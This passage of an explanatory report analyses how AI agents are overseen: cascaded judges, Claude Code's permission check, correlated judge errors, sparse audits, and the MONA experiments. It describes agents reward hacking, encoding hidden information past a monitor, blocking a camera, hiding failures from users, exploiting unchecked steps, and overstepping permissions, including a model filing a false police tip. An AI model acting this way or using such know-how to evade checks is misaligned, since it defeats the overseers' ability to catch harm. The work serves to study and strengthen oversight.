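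The length of a run also limits how well a judge can check it. The OSWorld-Pro judge read about 145,000 tokens per trajectory and up to 500 megabytes of screenshots in a single request. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests this large. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, image count or text length. At the same rate per step, a run of 2,347 steps would need about 6.2 million tokens, so an overseer would have to split it into pieces or have another model summarise it first. A judge that reads only one piece may miss harm that began in an earlier one. A summary will help only if it mentions the copying of the records, which at step 90 looked like an ordinary way to get test data.

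## What does a cheap first judge miss?

A cascade saves money because the stronger judge reads only the steps that the cheap first judge flags. Suppose the first judge costs *c*₁ per step, the second costs *c*₂, and the first flags a share *f* of all steps. The average cost per step is then

*c*₁ + *f* · *c*₂.

If the first judge costs 0.05 cents a step, the second costs 2 cents, and the first flags 10% of steps, the cascade costs 0.25 cents a step. A 200-step run then costs 50 cents, compared with $4 if the stronger judge read every step. Since most steps are harmless, the fraction flagged, *f*, is close to the first judge's false-alarm rate.

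The cascade catches a harmful step only if the first judge flags it and the second agrees. Write *r*₁ for the first judge's recall, and *r*₂ for the share of the harmful steps passed on that the second judge recognises. The cascade's recall is

*r*₁ · *r*₂,

which can never exceed *r*₁. Two judges that each recognise 90% of the harmful steps they see catch only 81% together, fewer than the first would catch alone. The reason to have a second judge is that false alarms multiply in the same way. If the first judge flags 10% of harmless steps and the second upholds 5% of those flags, the cascade blocks only 0.5% of harmless steps.

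### Claude Code's permission check

Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user before it ran a command, and users accepted 93% of these requests. In March 2026 Anthropic described an "auto mode" in which a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the first stage answers only yes or no and has instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model looks at the same input again and reasons before deciding. (Some kinds of action skip the check altogether.)

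| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overreaching action here is one where the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had allowed. The first stage flagged 93.4% of these actions and the two stages together blocked 83%, so the second stage upheld about 89% of the first stage's correct flags. It upheld only about 5% of the false alarms.

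The full check blocks slightly fewer harmful actions than the first stage alone, but that may well be a good tradeoff because it also blocks far fewer harmless ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, the first stage alone would block 93 harmful ones and about 8,500 harmless ones, while the full check would block 83 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones. In a run of 200 checked actions, the first stage alone would raise about 17 false alarms, close to the 20 blocks at which Claude Code stops and asks a person. The full check would raise fewer than one.

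The 17% is a rough estimate because it comes from only nine of 52 actions, and its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of actions, since 6.6% of 52 is 3.4. It may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. Anthropic also used these 52 actions to tune the first stage, so it probably misses more on new ones.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but the drawbacks of every version it tried outweighed the benefits.

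### Would a person do better?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the check with human approval. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding session and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran.) Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with the check's decisions on the same commands. The published counts imply this breakdown:

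| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the check caught 89%. The share people blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the check's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic published this study to explain why it was making the check the default for most customers, so it had an interest in the result. The setting was also artificial, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose from a bad command. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. An engineer looking after a live database might be much more careful, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves. But real users approve 97% of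 permission requests, which is consistent with many of them clicking without reading. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they may pay more attention when there is less to approve.

People caught six of the 116 commands that the check allowed (top row of the table). If their mistakes had nothing to do with the check's, they would have caught about 16. Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943.

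### Vague instructions

The check does much worse when the user's instructions are vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests, such as cancelling some old computing jobs when similar jobs belonged to other people. The check missed 70% of the unsafe actions that reached it (64 of 91) and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Each figure can be right for its own mix of cases, so an overseer needs a figure for the work its own agents do.

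Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found the main cause of such misses. They tested newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, on the same requests. The agents proposed 143 actions outside the permitted scope, and 132 of them broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the scope, and had the checks judge the same actions again:

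| | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

A more expensive judge did not work as well as that sentence. With a stronger model, Codex's check missed 82 of 84 out-of-scope actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code's missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused every second-stage request and the product treats a refusal as a block. The samples are small and the checks are inconsistent. Claude Code's check missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions.

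A judge can also miss a forbidden action because it lacks information. The checks in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't see the output of the agent's commands, so if the agent cancels a job by its number, they may be unable to tell whose job it is. Yang and colleagues tested ten model settings using one common procedure. When the scope was stated, these missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them. But Anthropic deliberately leaves the outputs out because they can contain text that an attacker has planted to mislead the model.

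### What cheap step judges get for their price

Fast, cheap decision models like the one that Fan and colleagues used are an obvious choice for the first stage. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested 22 of them by having them check synthetic actions against a list of rules such as "permanently deletes data". Given a one-sentence definition of each rule, a model called Jev 1.14 detected 89.3% of the violations but would have interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. With examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover, it detected 98.2% and would have interrupted 4.8%. It took 0.12 seconds per request and cost 46 cents per thousand requests, or about nine cents for a 200-step run.

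These numbers are impressive for the price, but Beno works for a company that makes approval software, and AI models wrote the test cases. On 16 new scenarios, Jev's recall was 95.6%. The rules also covered kinds of harm that someone had already described.

Cheap judges did much worse when they had to decide how useful a step was. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, had six models score every action in 462 runs of a text game about household tasks. In each run, some actions achieved part of the task, such as heating a mug, and others did nothing. If a run had five useful actions, the researchers took the judge's five highest scores and counted how many of the useful actions were missing. They did the same with the useless actions and the lowest scores. For five of the judges they give these figures:

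| Judge | Useful actions missed | Useless actions missed | Cost per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider v1.2 | 36.5% | 57.1% | 43% less than prompted Qwen |
| Qwen, prompted | 49.6% | 80.8% | – |
| Qwen, answering yes or no | 41.8% | 51.3% | about 1.5 times Decider |
| GPT Decisions | 50.2% | 61.1% | 28% less than GPT Luna |
| GPT Luna | 54.1% | 78.4% | – |

Decider and GPT Decisions are decision models built on the Qwen and GPT Luna models in the table. Each made fewer mistakes and cost less than the general model it was built on, when that model had to write out its score. So a more expensive judge doesn't reliably have a lower miss rate, at least among models this cheap.

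None of these actions was harmful, and a judge that can't distinguish useful actions from useless ones might still detect the deletion of a database. But the judges were given the whole run, which a live check wouldn't have. When Jev was given only the steps up to the action in question, it gave a high score to putting an unheated mug away and low scores to the steps needed to heat it. Adding the rest of the run moved each action an average of 3.3 places in its ranking. Liu and colleagues conclude that decision models are better suited to scoring actions afterwards than to filtering them as they happen.

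### Average recall and weak spots

A judge's average recall depends on how common each kind of harm is in the test. Suppose 60% of the harmful steps in a test are deletions, 30% are data leaks, and 10% are wrong charges to customers. If the judge catches 95% of the deletions, 90% of the leaks, and 20% of the wrong charges, its average recall is 86%. But if an agent's only harmful steps are wrong charges, the judge catches just 20% of them. If the firm improves the judge until it catches every deletion, the average rises to 89%, but the judge still catches only 20% of that agent's harmful steps.

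An agent that knew this and wanted to do harm would compare the kinds of harm by how much it would gain from each and how likely each was to get past the judge. It might learn about the judge from the reasons given for earlier blocks. The agent and the judge might also be the same model. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used Qwen 3.7 Max for both, so the two were likely to judge the same actions harmless.

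This problem can arise without scheming. If an agent mistakes a colleague's folder for its own, a judge built on the same model may make the same mistake from the same evidence. The judge then does worst on the errors the agent is most likely to make. Anthropic's check missed 17% of real overreaching actions but only 5.7% of synthetic leaks. This would fit the explanation, although the leaks may just have been easier to recognise.

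Tests in other fields show that accuracy can vary widely between kinds of harm. *BoardSafety* (2026) asked six models whether operations on electronic circuit boards were safe. They classified 66% to 84% of clear violations correctly. On cases where the right answer was that essential information was missing, they scored between 0% and 19.5%, because they hardly ever gave that answer. These cases made up only 13.8% of the benchmark, so they had a limited effect on the average. They also resemble the situation of a permission check that has no information about whose job it is reviewing.

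A high detection score can also be misleading if the judge flags most safe actions too. *WAtcher* (2026) tested ten AI judges on robot actions, including cuts with a knife near a person's hand. Eight judges detected every dangerous cut, but seven of those also flagged at least 86% of the safe ones. They were reacting to the knife and largely ignoring where the hand was. As the first stage of a cascade, such a judge would catch every dangerous cut but save the second judge almost no work, because it would pass on nearly every cut.

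Overseers can look for weak spots and repair them. Anthropic had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test its check with synthetic attacks, and then gave the check more information about the systems it was protecting. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the improved check caught about half of those the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

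### Judges that share mistakes

Adding another judge seems an easy way to cover the first one's weak spots. How well this works depends on whether the two judges miss the same steps. If each misses a share *m* of harmful steps and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss a given harmful step with probability

*m*² + *ρ* · *m*(1 − *m*).

The correlation is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they miss exactly the same steps. With *m* = 20%, and an overseer who blocks a step if either judge flags it, the effect is large:

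| Correlation | Both miss | Recall if either can block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 83.2% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second judge adds only about three percentage points to the 80% that the first achieves alone.

A cascade, by contrast, blocks a step only if both judges flag it. Here, a correlation of 0.4 between the judges raises recall from 64% to 70%, because the second judge overturns fewer of the first one's correct flags. But however different the judges are, the second can't catch bad steps that the first one misses.

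Measurements suggest that AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models improve. In its tests, AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

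Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such overlap does to a panel. The average correlation between the errors of nine judges from seven model families was 0.391. A standard formula then gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

With this correlation, any number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the majority.

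Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often every model fails on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems with checkable answers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.1% to 2.3% that the pairwise correlations would predict. That is only 17 problems, but no vote among those models could have solved any of them. On a mixed set of questions, errors in a group of 15 models were only slightly more correlated within a model family (0.53) than between families (0.46). Using a second judge from another company therefore helps, but perhaps not much.

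Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

Most of these studies used exam questions or forecasts, and judges of harmful steps could share more or fewer errors than these studies found. The robot study, *WAtcher*, is closer to that task. At least eight of its ten judges missed the same 26 hazards, and averaging all ten judges' probabilities gave a balanced accuracy of only 69%, where guessing would score 50%. The paper's own safety system, which uses a model to predict the results of the robot's actions, detected 22 of those 26. A judge with different information may be more useful than another model reading the same text.

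### Misses that nobody looks for

A medical test can look better than it is if only people who test positive have the definitive examination. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a study with this bias finds too few of the cases the test missed, so it overestimates the test's sensitivity, the medical term for recall.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

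| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan seems to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans. If the rest had cancer at the same rate, about 50 of the 400 patients with normal scans had cancer, along with about 67 of the 100 with abnormal scans. The scan's recall would therefore be 67 out of 117, or 57%.

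This problem is most extreme in a cascade where the stronger judge sees only flagged steps. The firm never finds the first judge's misses, so its records are consistent with a recall of 100%. The same bias can affect a test set. Anthropic's 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they couldn't include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

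The remedy is to send the stronger judge a random sample of the unflagged steps as well. Suppose a firm's agents take 100,000 steps in a month. The first judge flags 8,500 of them, and the stronger judge confirms that 90 are harmful. The firm then audits 1,000 of the 91,500 unflagged steps, chosen at random, and finds two harmful ones. The estimated number of misses is

2/1,000 × 91,500 = 183,

so the first judge's recall is about 90/(90 + 183), or 33%. Simply counting the harmful steps that the firm has found would give 90 out of 92, or 98%.

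The estimate of 33% is very uncertain because it depends on two steps. A 95% interval for the recall runs from about 12% to 80%. Cronin and Vickers warn about this problem. In their cancer example, finding one missed case instead of two raises the corrected recall from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

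A larger audit would make the estimate more precise. If the firm audited 10,000 unflagged steps and found 20 harmful ones, the estimated recall would still be 33%, but the interval would narrow to about 24% to 45%. An audit that finds no harmful steps also has to be large. If the firm found none in 1,000 steps, the miss rate among unflagged steps could still be 0.3%, or about 270 misses, which would put the recall as low as 25%. To show with 95% confidence that the first judge catches at least 80% of harmful steps, the firm would need to audit about 12,200 unflagged steps and find no harmful ones. At two cents per step, this would cost $244, which a firm of this size could easily afford. People who take a minute per step would need about 200 hours.

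Random audits also give the cascade some chance of catching harm that the first judge never flags. If the overseer audits a share *a* of the unflagged steps, the cost per step becomes

*c*₁ + (*f* + *a*(1 − *f*)) · *c*₂.

At the prices given at the start of this section, auditing 5% of the unflagged steps raises the cost of a 200-step run from 50 cents to 68 cents. A harmful step that the first judge can't detect then has up to a 5% chance of being caught, instead of none. The overseer can favor steps that the first judge nearly flagged, as long as every step has some chance of being audited.

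All of this assumes the auditor recognises what the first judge missed. If it recognises only half the misses, the true number is twice the estimate. In Anthropic's study, people caught 5% of the dangerous commands that the check had allowed, and auditors with the same catch rate would find one miss in 20. A firm can help its auditors do better by giving them the command outputs, the later steps of the run and a comparison of the system before and after. A live check can't have most of that information because it runs before the action.

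## Does training with sparse checks teach an agent to use the gaps?

Training with sparse checks can teach an agent to use the gaps, depending mainly on what reward unchecked steps receive and whether the agent can tell which steps are unchecked. Many agents learn through reinforcement learning, in which the agent repeatedly attempts tasks, a program or judge gives its actions numerical rewards, and training makes actions followed by higher rewards more likely. If careless steps receive higher rewards than careful ones when unchecked, training will make careless steps more common.

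A judge might score an acceptable step +1 and a harmful one −1, but see only a tenth of the steps. The training software still needs a number for each of the others. It could enter zero, use an estimate, or credit each step with rewards that come later in the run.

### Entering zero for unchecked steps

A reward of zero for an unchecked step is better than the −1 for failing a check and worse than the +1 for passing one. If the agent can influence whether a check happens, for instance by asking for a review, training will teach it to seek checks when its work is good and avoid them when it isn't.

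Even an agent with no such influence may learn to take harmful shortcuts if it also gets a reward for finishing the task. Suppose a harmful shortcut makes success more likely, which adds 0.3 to the agent's average reward. If the judge scored every step, the shortcut would score 2 points lower than an acceptable step, and training would discourage it. If the judge checks only a tenth of the steps, the average penalty is 0.2, so training encourages the shortcut. The same happens whenever the judge checks less than 15% of the steps.

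*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi and colleagues, 2024) treats missing rewards differently. It builds on the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In a "monitored" version, a separate process determines whether the agent sees the reward, but the reward exists either way. In one example, an agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, but it receives a penalty for doing so. The best policy is to go straight to the goal with monitoring off, because the agent earns the same reward for reaching the goal whether or not it sees that reward.

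Hidden rewards are different from rare ones. When rewards are rare, a zero means that nothing good or bad has happened yet, but a hidden reward could have any value. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but its task hasn't changed. Training software should therefore treat an unchecked step as missing data, not as a step that scored zero.

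### Dividing scores by the chance of a check

If the overseer checks each step at random with a known probability *s*, a simple correction is available. Let *x* be the score that the judge would give. The reward is *x*/*s* if the judge checks the step and zero if not, so its average is

*s* · (*x*/*s*) + (1 − *s*) · 0 = *x*.

On average, every action now earns the same reward as it would if the judge scored every step. The shortcut again lowers the reward by 2 points, so training discourages it.

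The drawback is noise. With scores of +1 and −1, the squared reward is 1/*s*² on a checked step and zero on any other, which averages 1/*s*. The variance is this average minus the square of the mean. If the mean score is 0.5, the variance is therefore 1/*s* − 0.25:

| Share of steps checked | Reward on a checked step | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +1 or −1 | 0.75 |
| 50% | +2 or −2 | 1.75 |
| 10% | +10 or −10 | 9.75 |
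| 2% | +50 or −50 | 49.75 |

Checking a tenth of the steps instead of all of them makes the variance 13 times as large, so measuring the average reward as precisely takes 13 times as many steps. But the judge checks only a tenth of those steps, so the number of checks rises by 30%.

If every step has the same chance of a check and there is no other reward, the division only rescales the scores, so the overseer could leave it out. The division matters when training also rewards the agent for finishing the task, or when some steps are more likely to be checked than others. In the weighted sample described earlier, a high-stakes step had a 69% chance of a check and an ordinary step 6.9%. Without the division, training would discourage harm on ordinary steps only a tenth as strongly as on high-stakes steps. Training software that clips rewards to between −1 and +1, a common precaution, would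 undo the correction.

A correct average also helps little if the harm is rare. Suppose an agent deletes something important once in 1,000 runs. With checks on 10% of steps, training penalises the deletion once in 10,000 runs on average, and there is a 37% chance that 10,000 runs include no penalty.

### Filling the gaps with an estimate

An overseer can reduce the noise by having a cheap judge score every step and a careful judge score a random tenth, but training can still reward errors if the careful score just replaces the cheap one on steps that have both. Suppose the cheap judge gives a wrong customer charge +1 and the careful judge gives it −1. The wrong charge then earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, so training encourages it.

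The solution is to correct the cheap score *c* by the difference between the judges, divided by *s*. A step that only the cheap judge sees earns *c*, and a step that both see earns

*c* + (*x* − *c*)/*s*.

A wrong charge now earns +1 nine times in ten and 1 − 2/0.1 = −19 the other time, which averages to the careful judge's score of −1. The correction adds no noise where the judges agree. Even if the overseer just uses the mean score of 0.5 as the estimate for every step, the variance in the earlier example falls from 9.75 to 7.5. None of this helps with harm that the careful judge also scores as acceptable.

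### Steps the agent knows are never checked

If a step has no chance of being checked, we can't correct for missing checks by dividing by that chance, and the judge's approval gives no training signal for that step. This may not matter if the agent can't tell such steps from the others, because it then can't behave differently on them. But if checks come at every 25th step and the agent can count, training can shape its behaviour on checked and unchecked steps separately.

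Leaving a step unchecked doesn't in itself push the agent towards harm. Good habits learned on checked steps may well carry over to unchecked ones, since the same network produces both. But if they don't, the judge gives no score that would correct the agent, and nothing offsets the reward for finishing the task. A shortcut that adds 0.3, or even 0.01, to that reward is then worth taking.

According to *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025), earlier methods for learning to predict hidden rewards assumed a small number of states and required the agent to observe the reward for every combination of state and action at least once. A coding agent's work meets neither condition, so theory is of limited help here.

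*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* considers rewards that the agent can never see. In its example, going up leads to gold bars, while going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, and the agent can never observe which. An agent using the paper's method assumes the worst and goes up. A firm could similarly treat any kind of action that nobody has ever checked as harmful. That would be safe, but it might discourage a lot of useful work.

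### Credit from later steps

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step is credited with later rewards as well as its own. Training tries to increase the return,

*r*ᵢ + *γ* · *r*ᵢ₊₁ + *γ*² · *r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ᵢ is the reward for step *i*, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. This is how an agent learns to do things that pay off only later. The billing agent may find the right file at step 20, but its tests don't pass until step 200.

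By the same arithmetic, training can reward an agent for preparing to use a gap. Suppose that at step 30 the agent postpones some work until after the last checkpoint. The judge flags this as slightly odd and scores it −0.1. At step 190 the agent takes a shortcut that no judge checks and earns +1. With *γ* = 1, these two rewards give step 30 a return of 0.9, so training makes the postponement more likely despite its negative score. Checking step 30 every time wouldn't change this unless the penalty were much larger.

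Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose removing this incentive with MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the agent on only the current step's reward, as if *γ* were zero. To keep the agent useful on long tasks, an overseer adds an approval score that estimates how much the step will help with the rest of the task. Finding the right file still earns credit, because the overseer can see why it helps, but the postponement at step 30 earns only its −0.1.

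The paper also proves that an agent choosing an action under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while under MONA it has an incentive to control only the action's immediate result and the reward and approval for that action. An agent trained with MONA can still gain by making the current step look better than it is.

### The MONA experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings that allowed reward hacking, where agents earn high rewards in ways the designers didn't want. In the first two, which used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, both training methods used the same feedback and differed only in whether rewards for the second step also counted towards the first.

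In the programming test, the agent wrote ten test cases for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored the test cases for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents did better than the MONA agents on their own tests but worse on a separate set of good ones. The model could already solve these problems, so the researchers had told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

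In the second test, the agent summarised invented loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one based only on its summary. Nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

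The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly and the monitor hardly ever penalised it. But its decisions became much worse when the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities, so its summaries must have conveyed nationality in a way the monitor missed. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing nationalities made no difference. But the monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to avoid mentioning nationality. When the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, the results were much the same. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject.

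The third test is the closest to an agent creating its own gap in oversight. In a small grid world, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera watches the hole, and the run ends when the camera sees a box go in, so the agent should score once. But it can also push a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated these rates from the results that Farquhar and colleagues had released:

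| | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Intended behaviour | 7.7% | 99.9% |

MONA also trained the trick out of an agent that blocked the camera every time at the start of training. The approval scores in these runs came from a simulated overseer that already knew the ideal way to do the task. Heath replaced this overseer with a model that had to learn what to approve. The best agent trained this way never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they may have needed more training.

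The three tests support the claim that ordinary training can teach an agent to set up a later reward that its overseers wouldn't want, and that MONA can prevent this. But none of them left steps unchecked at random. The gaps came from things the judge ignored, failed to recognise or could no longer see. A firm could combine MONA with random checks by dividing the approval scores by *s*. An unchecked step would then get less feedback than in ordinary training, because later rewards would no longer reach it.

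### What MONA leaves open

MONA removes the reward for preparing to use a gap, but not the reward for using it. In the earlier example, the shortcut at step 190 still earns its +1. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't address reward hacking within a single step. In the programming test, an agent could write code that just listed the expected answer for each test case, but a penalty for long code outweighed the reward for doing so. In general, the researchers advise keeping steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

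Approval also must not depend on what happens after the step. The researchers tried scoring each loan summary by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking whether it was right. The agent again learned to convey nationality, even under MONA. This creates a trade-off for overseers, because later steps and the final state of the system help a judge recognise harm. A firm can safely use that evidence to investigate a run, but if it also uses the evidence to reward or penalise earlier steps, it brings back some of the incentive that MONA removes.

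Training an agent this way also limits its performance, because it won't learn strategies that its overseer can't understand, including very good ones. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time and recommended better monitoring first. They intended MONA for much more capable agents, whose mistakes or misbehaviour people might be unable to recognise.

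An agent may also prepare for a gap for reasons that didn't come from this training. In a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah point out that an agent's goals may differ from its reward. It might reason about its situation during a task and choose a step that commits it to pursuing those goals later. MONA gives it no incentive to do so, but doesn't penalise the step if it looks useful to the overseer. MONA therefore defends against habits that training would otherwise teach, but only partially against scheming.

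### Feedback from people who see only part of a run

Many models also learn from people who compare two runs and choose the one they think is better. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when those people see only part of each run. In their analysis, a person forms beliefs about the part they can't see, and the better one run seems than the other under those beliefs, the more likely the person is to choose it. With unlimited comparisons, training produces the agent whose runs look best to these people, even if another agent's runs are better.

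They prove that if these two agents differ, the one that looks best must have at least one of two faults compared with the one that is best. In "deceptive inflation", people overestimate the agent more, which makes it look better. In "overjustification", people underestimate the agent less, but it actually performs worse. An agent has the second fault if it tries to prove it did the work by filling the log with details the user would rather not read.

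An invented example shows how the first can arise. Suppose a failed software installation is worth −5 to a user if the agent shows the error message and −6 if the agent hides it. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. If the log shows nothing, the user can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt, so a user who puts the chance of a hidden failure at *p* values that log at −6*p*. Hiding the failure looks better than showing it whenever −6*p* is greater than −5, so training favours concealment unless the user is at least 83% sure that an empty log means a failure.

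Lang and colleagues tested four versions of two similar installation tasks with a simulated person. An agent trained the ordinary way chose the wrong action in all four. An agent whose training accounted for exactly what the person could see and believed chose the right one in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. Knowing the person's beliefs isn't always enough, because an agent can learn only the average value of two outcomes from feedback if they look identical to the person. The tasks are tiny, but the paper also cites two experimental studies from 2024 in which training on feedback from people with limited information or time led to deceptive behaviour.

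The theorem assumes that the same run always produces the same observations. This assumption fits a fixed schedule of checks better than random audits, where the agent can't ensure that a particular step goes unseen. Random audits could also help people interpret what they don't see. If audits find failures behind nine in ten silent logs, a user who knows this will no longer prefer silent logs to visible errors.

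### Measured work can crowd out the rest

Sparse checks can do damage even if nobody hides anything. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses schools that pay teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure. In the paper's model, a worker divides attention between tasks and finds extra attention equally tiring whichever task it goes to. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. Workers will do a certain amount without any bonus.

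If the job is worthless unless the worker pays some attention to a task that nobody can measure, the best bonus is zero. This holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, because any bonus would draw all of the worker's attention to the measured task. In less extreme cases, and ignoring risk, the best bonus for an extra unit of measured work is

*B*₁ − *d* · *B*₂,

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of an extra unit of measured and unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If both are worth 1 and *d* is 0.5, the bonus should be 0.5. If the two kinds of work help each other, *d* is negative and the bonus should be higher than 1.

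An AI agent often has a limited number of steps or tokens. Training that rewards only checked steps could teach it to spend more of them on the tests and the final report, and fewer on finding out whether a folder holds the only copy of something. The agent that Fan and colleagues trained, which learned to look around because that earned credit, seems to have had this problem. Random checks help when some steps would otherwise never get a score, but they don't help with qualities that the judge doesn't score on any step, such as the coverage of the test cases in the MONA experiment.

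Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two other remedies. One is to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a bonus for the measured tasks can't draw attention from the others. A firm could likewise train one agent to write tests and another to write code, without using the coding agent's reward to train the test writer. The other remedy is to restrict what workers may do when their performance is hard to measure. If nobody can reliably score how carefully an agent handles files, the firm can deny it permission to delete them.

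## What have current AI agents done where checks were missing or late?

AI agents overstepped their instructions on real systems several times in 2026, and people sometimes took months to notice. The evidence for this is strong, because the organisations running the agents found the incidents in their own records and published them. The evidence that models behave differently when they think someone is testing or watching them is weaker and more mixed. Nobody seems to have caught an agent timing harm to fit a schedule of checks, but few people appear to have looked for that specifically.

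### Overstepping that went unnoticed

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for tips about murders, and the model filled it in as if it might have information.

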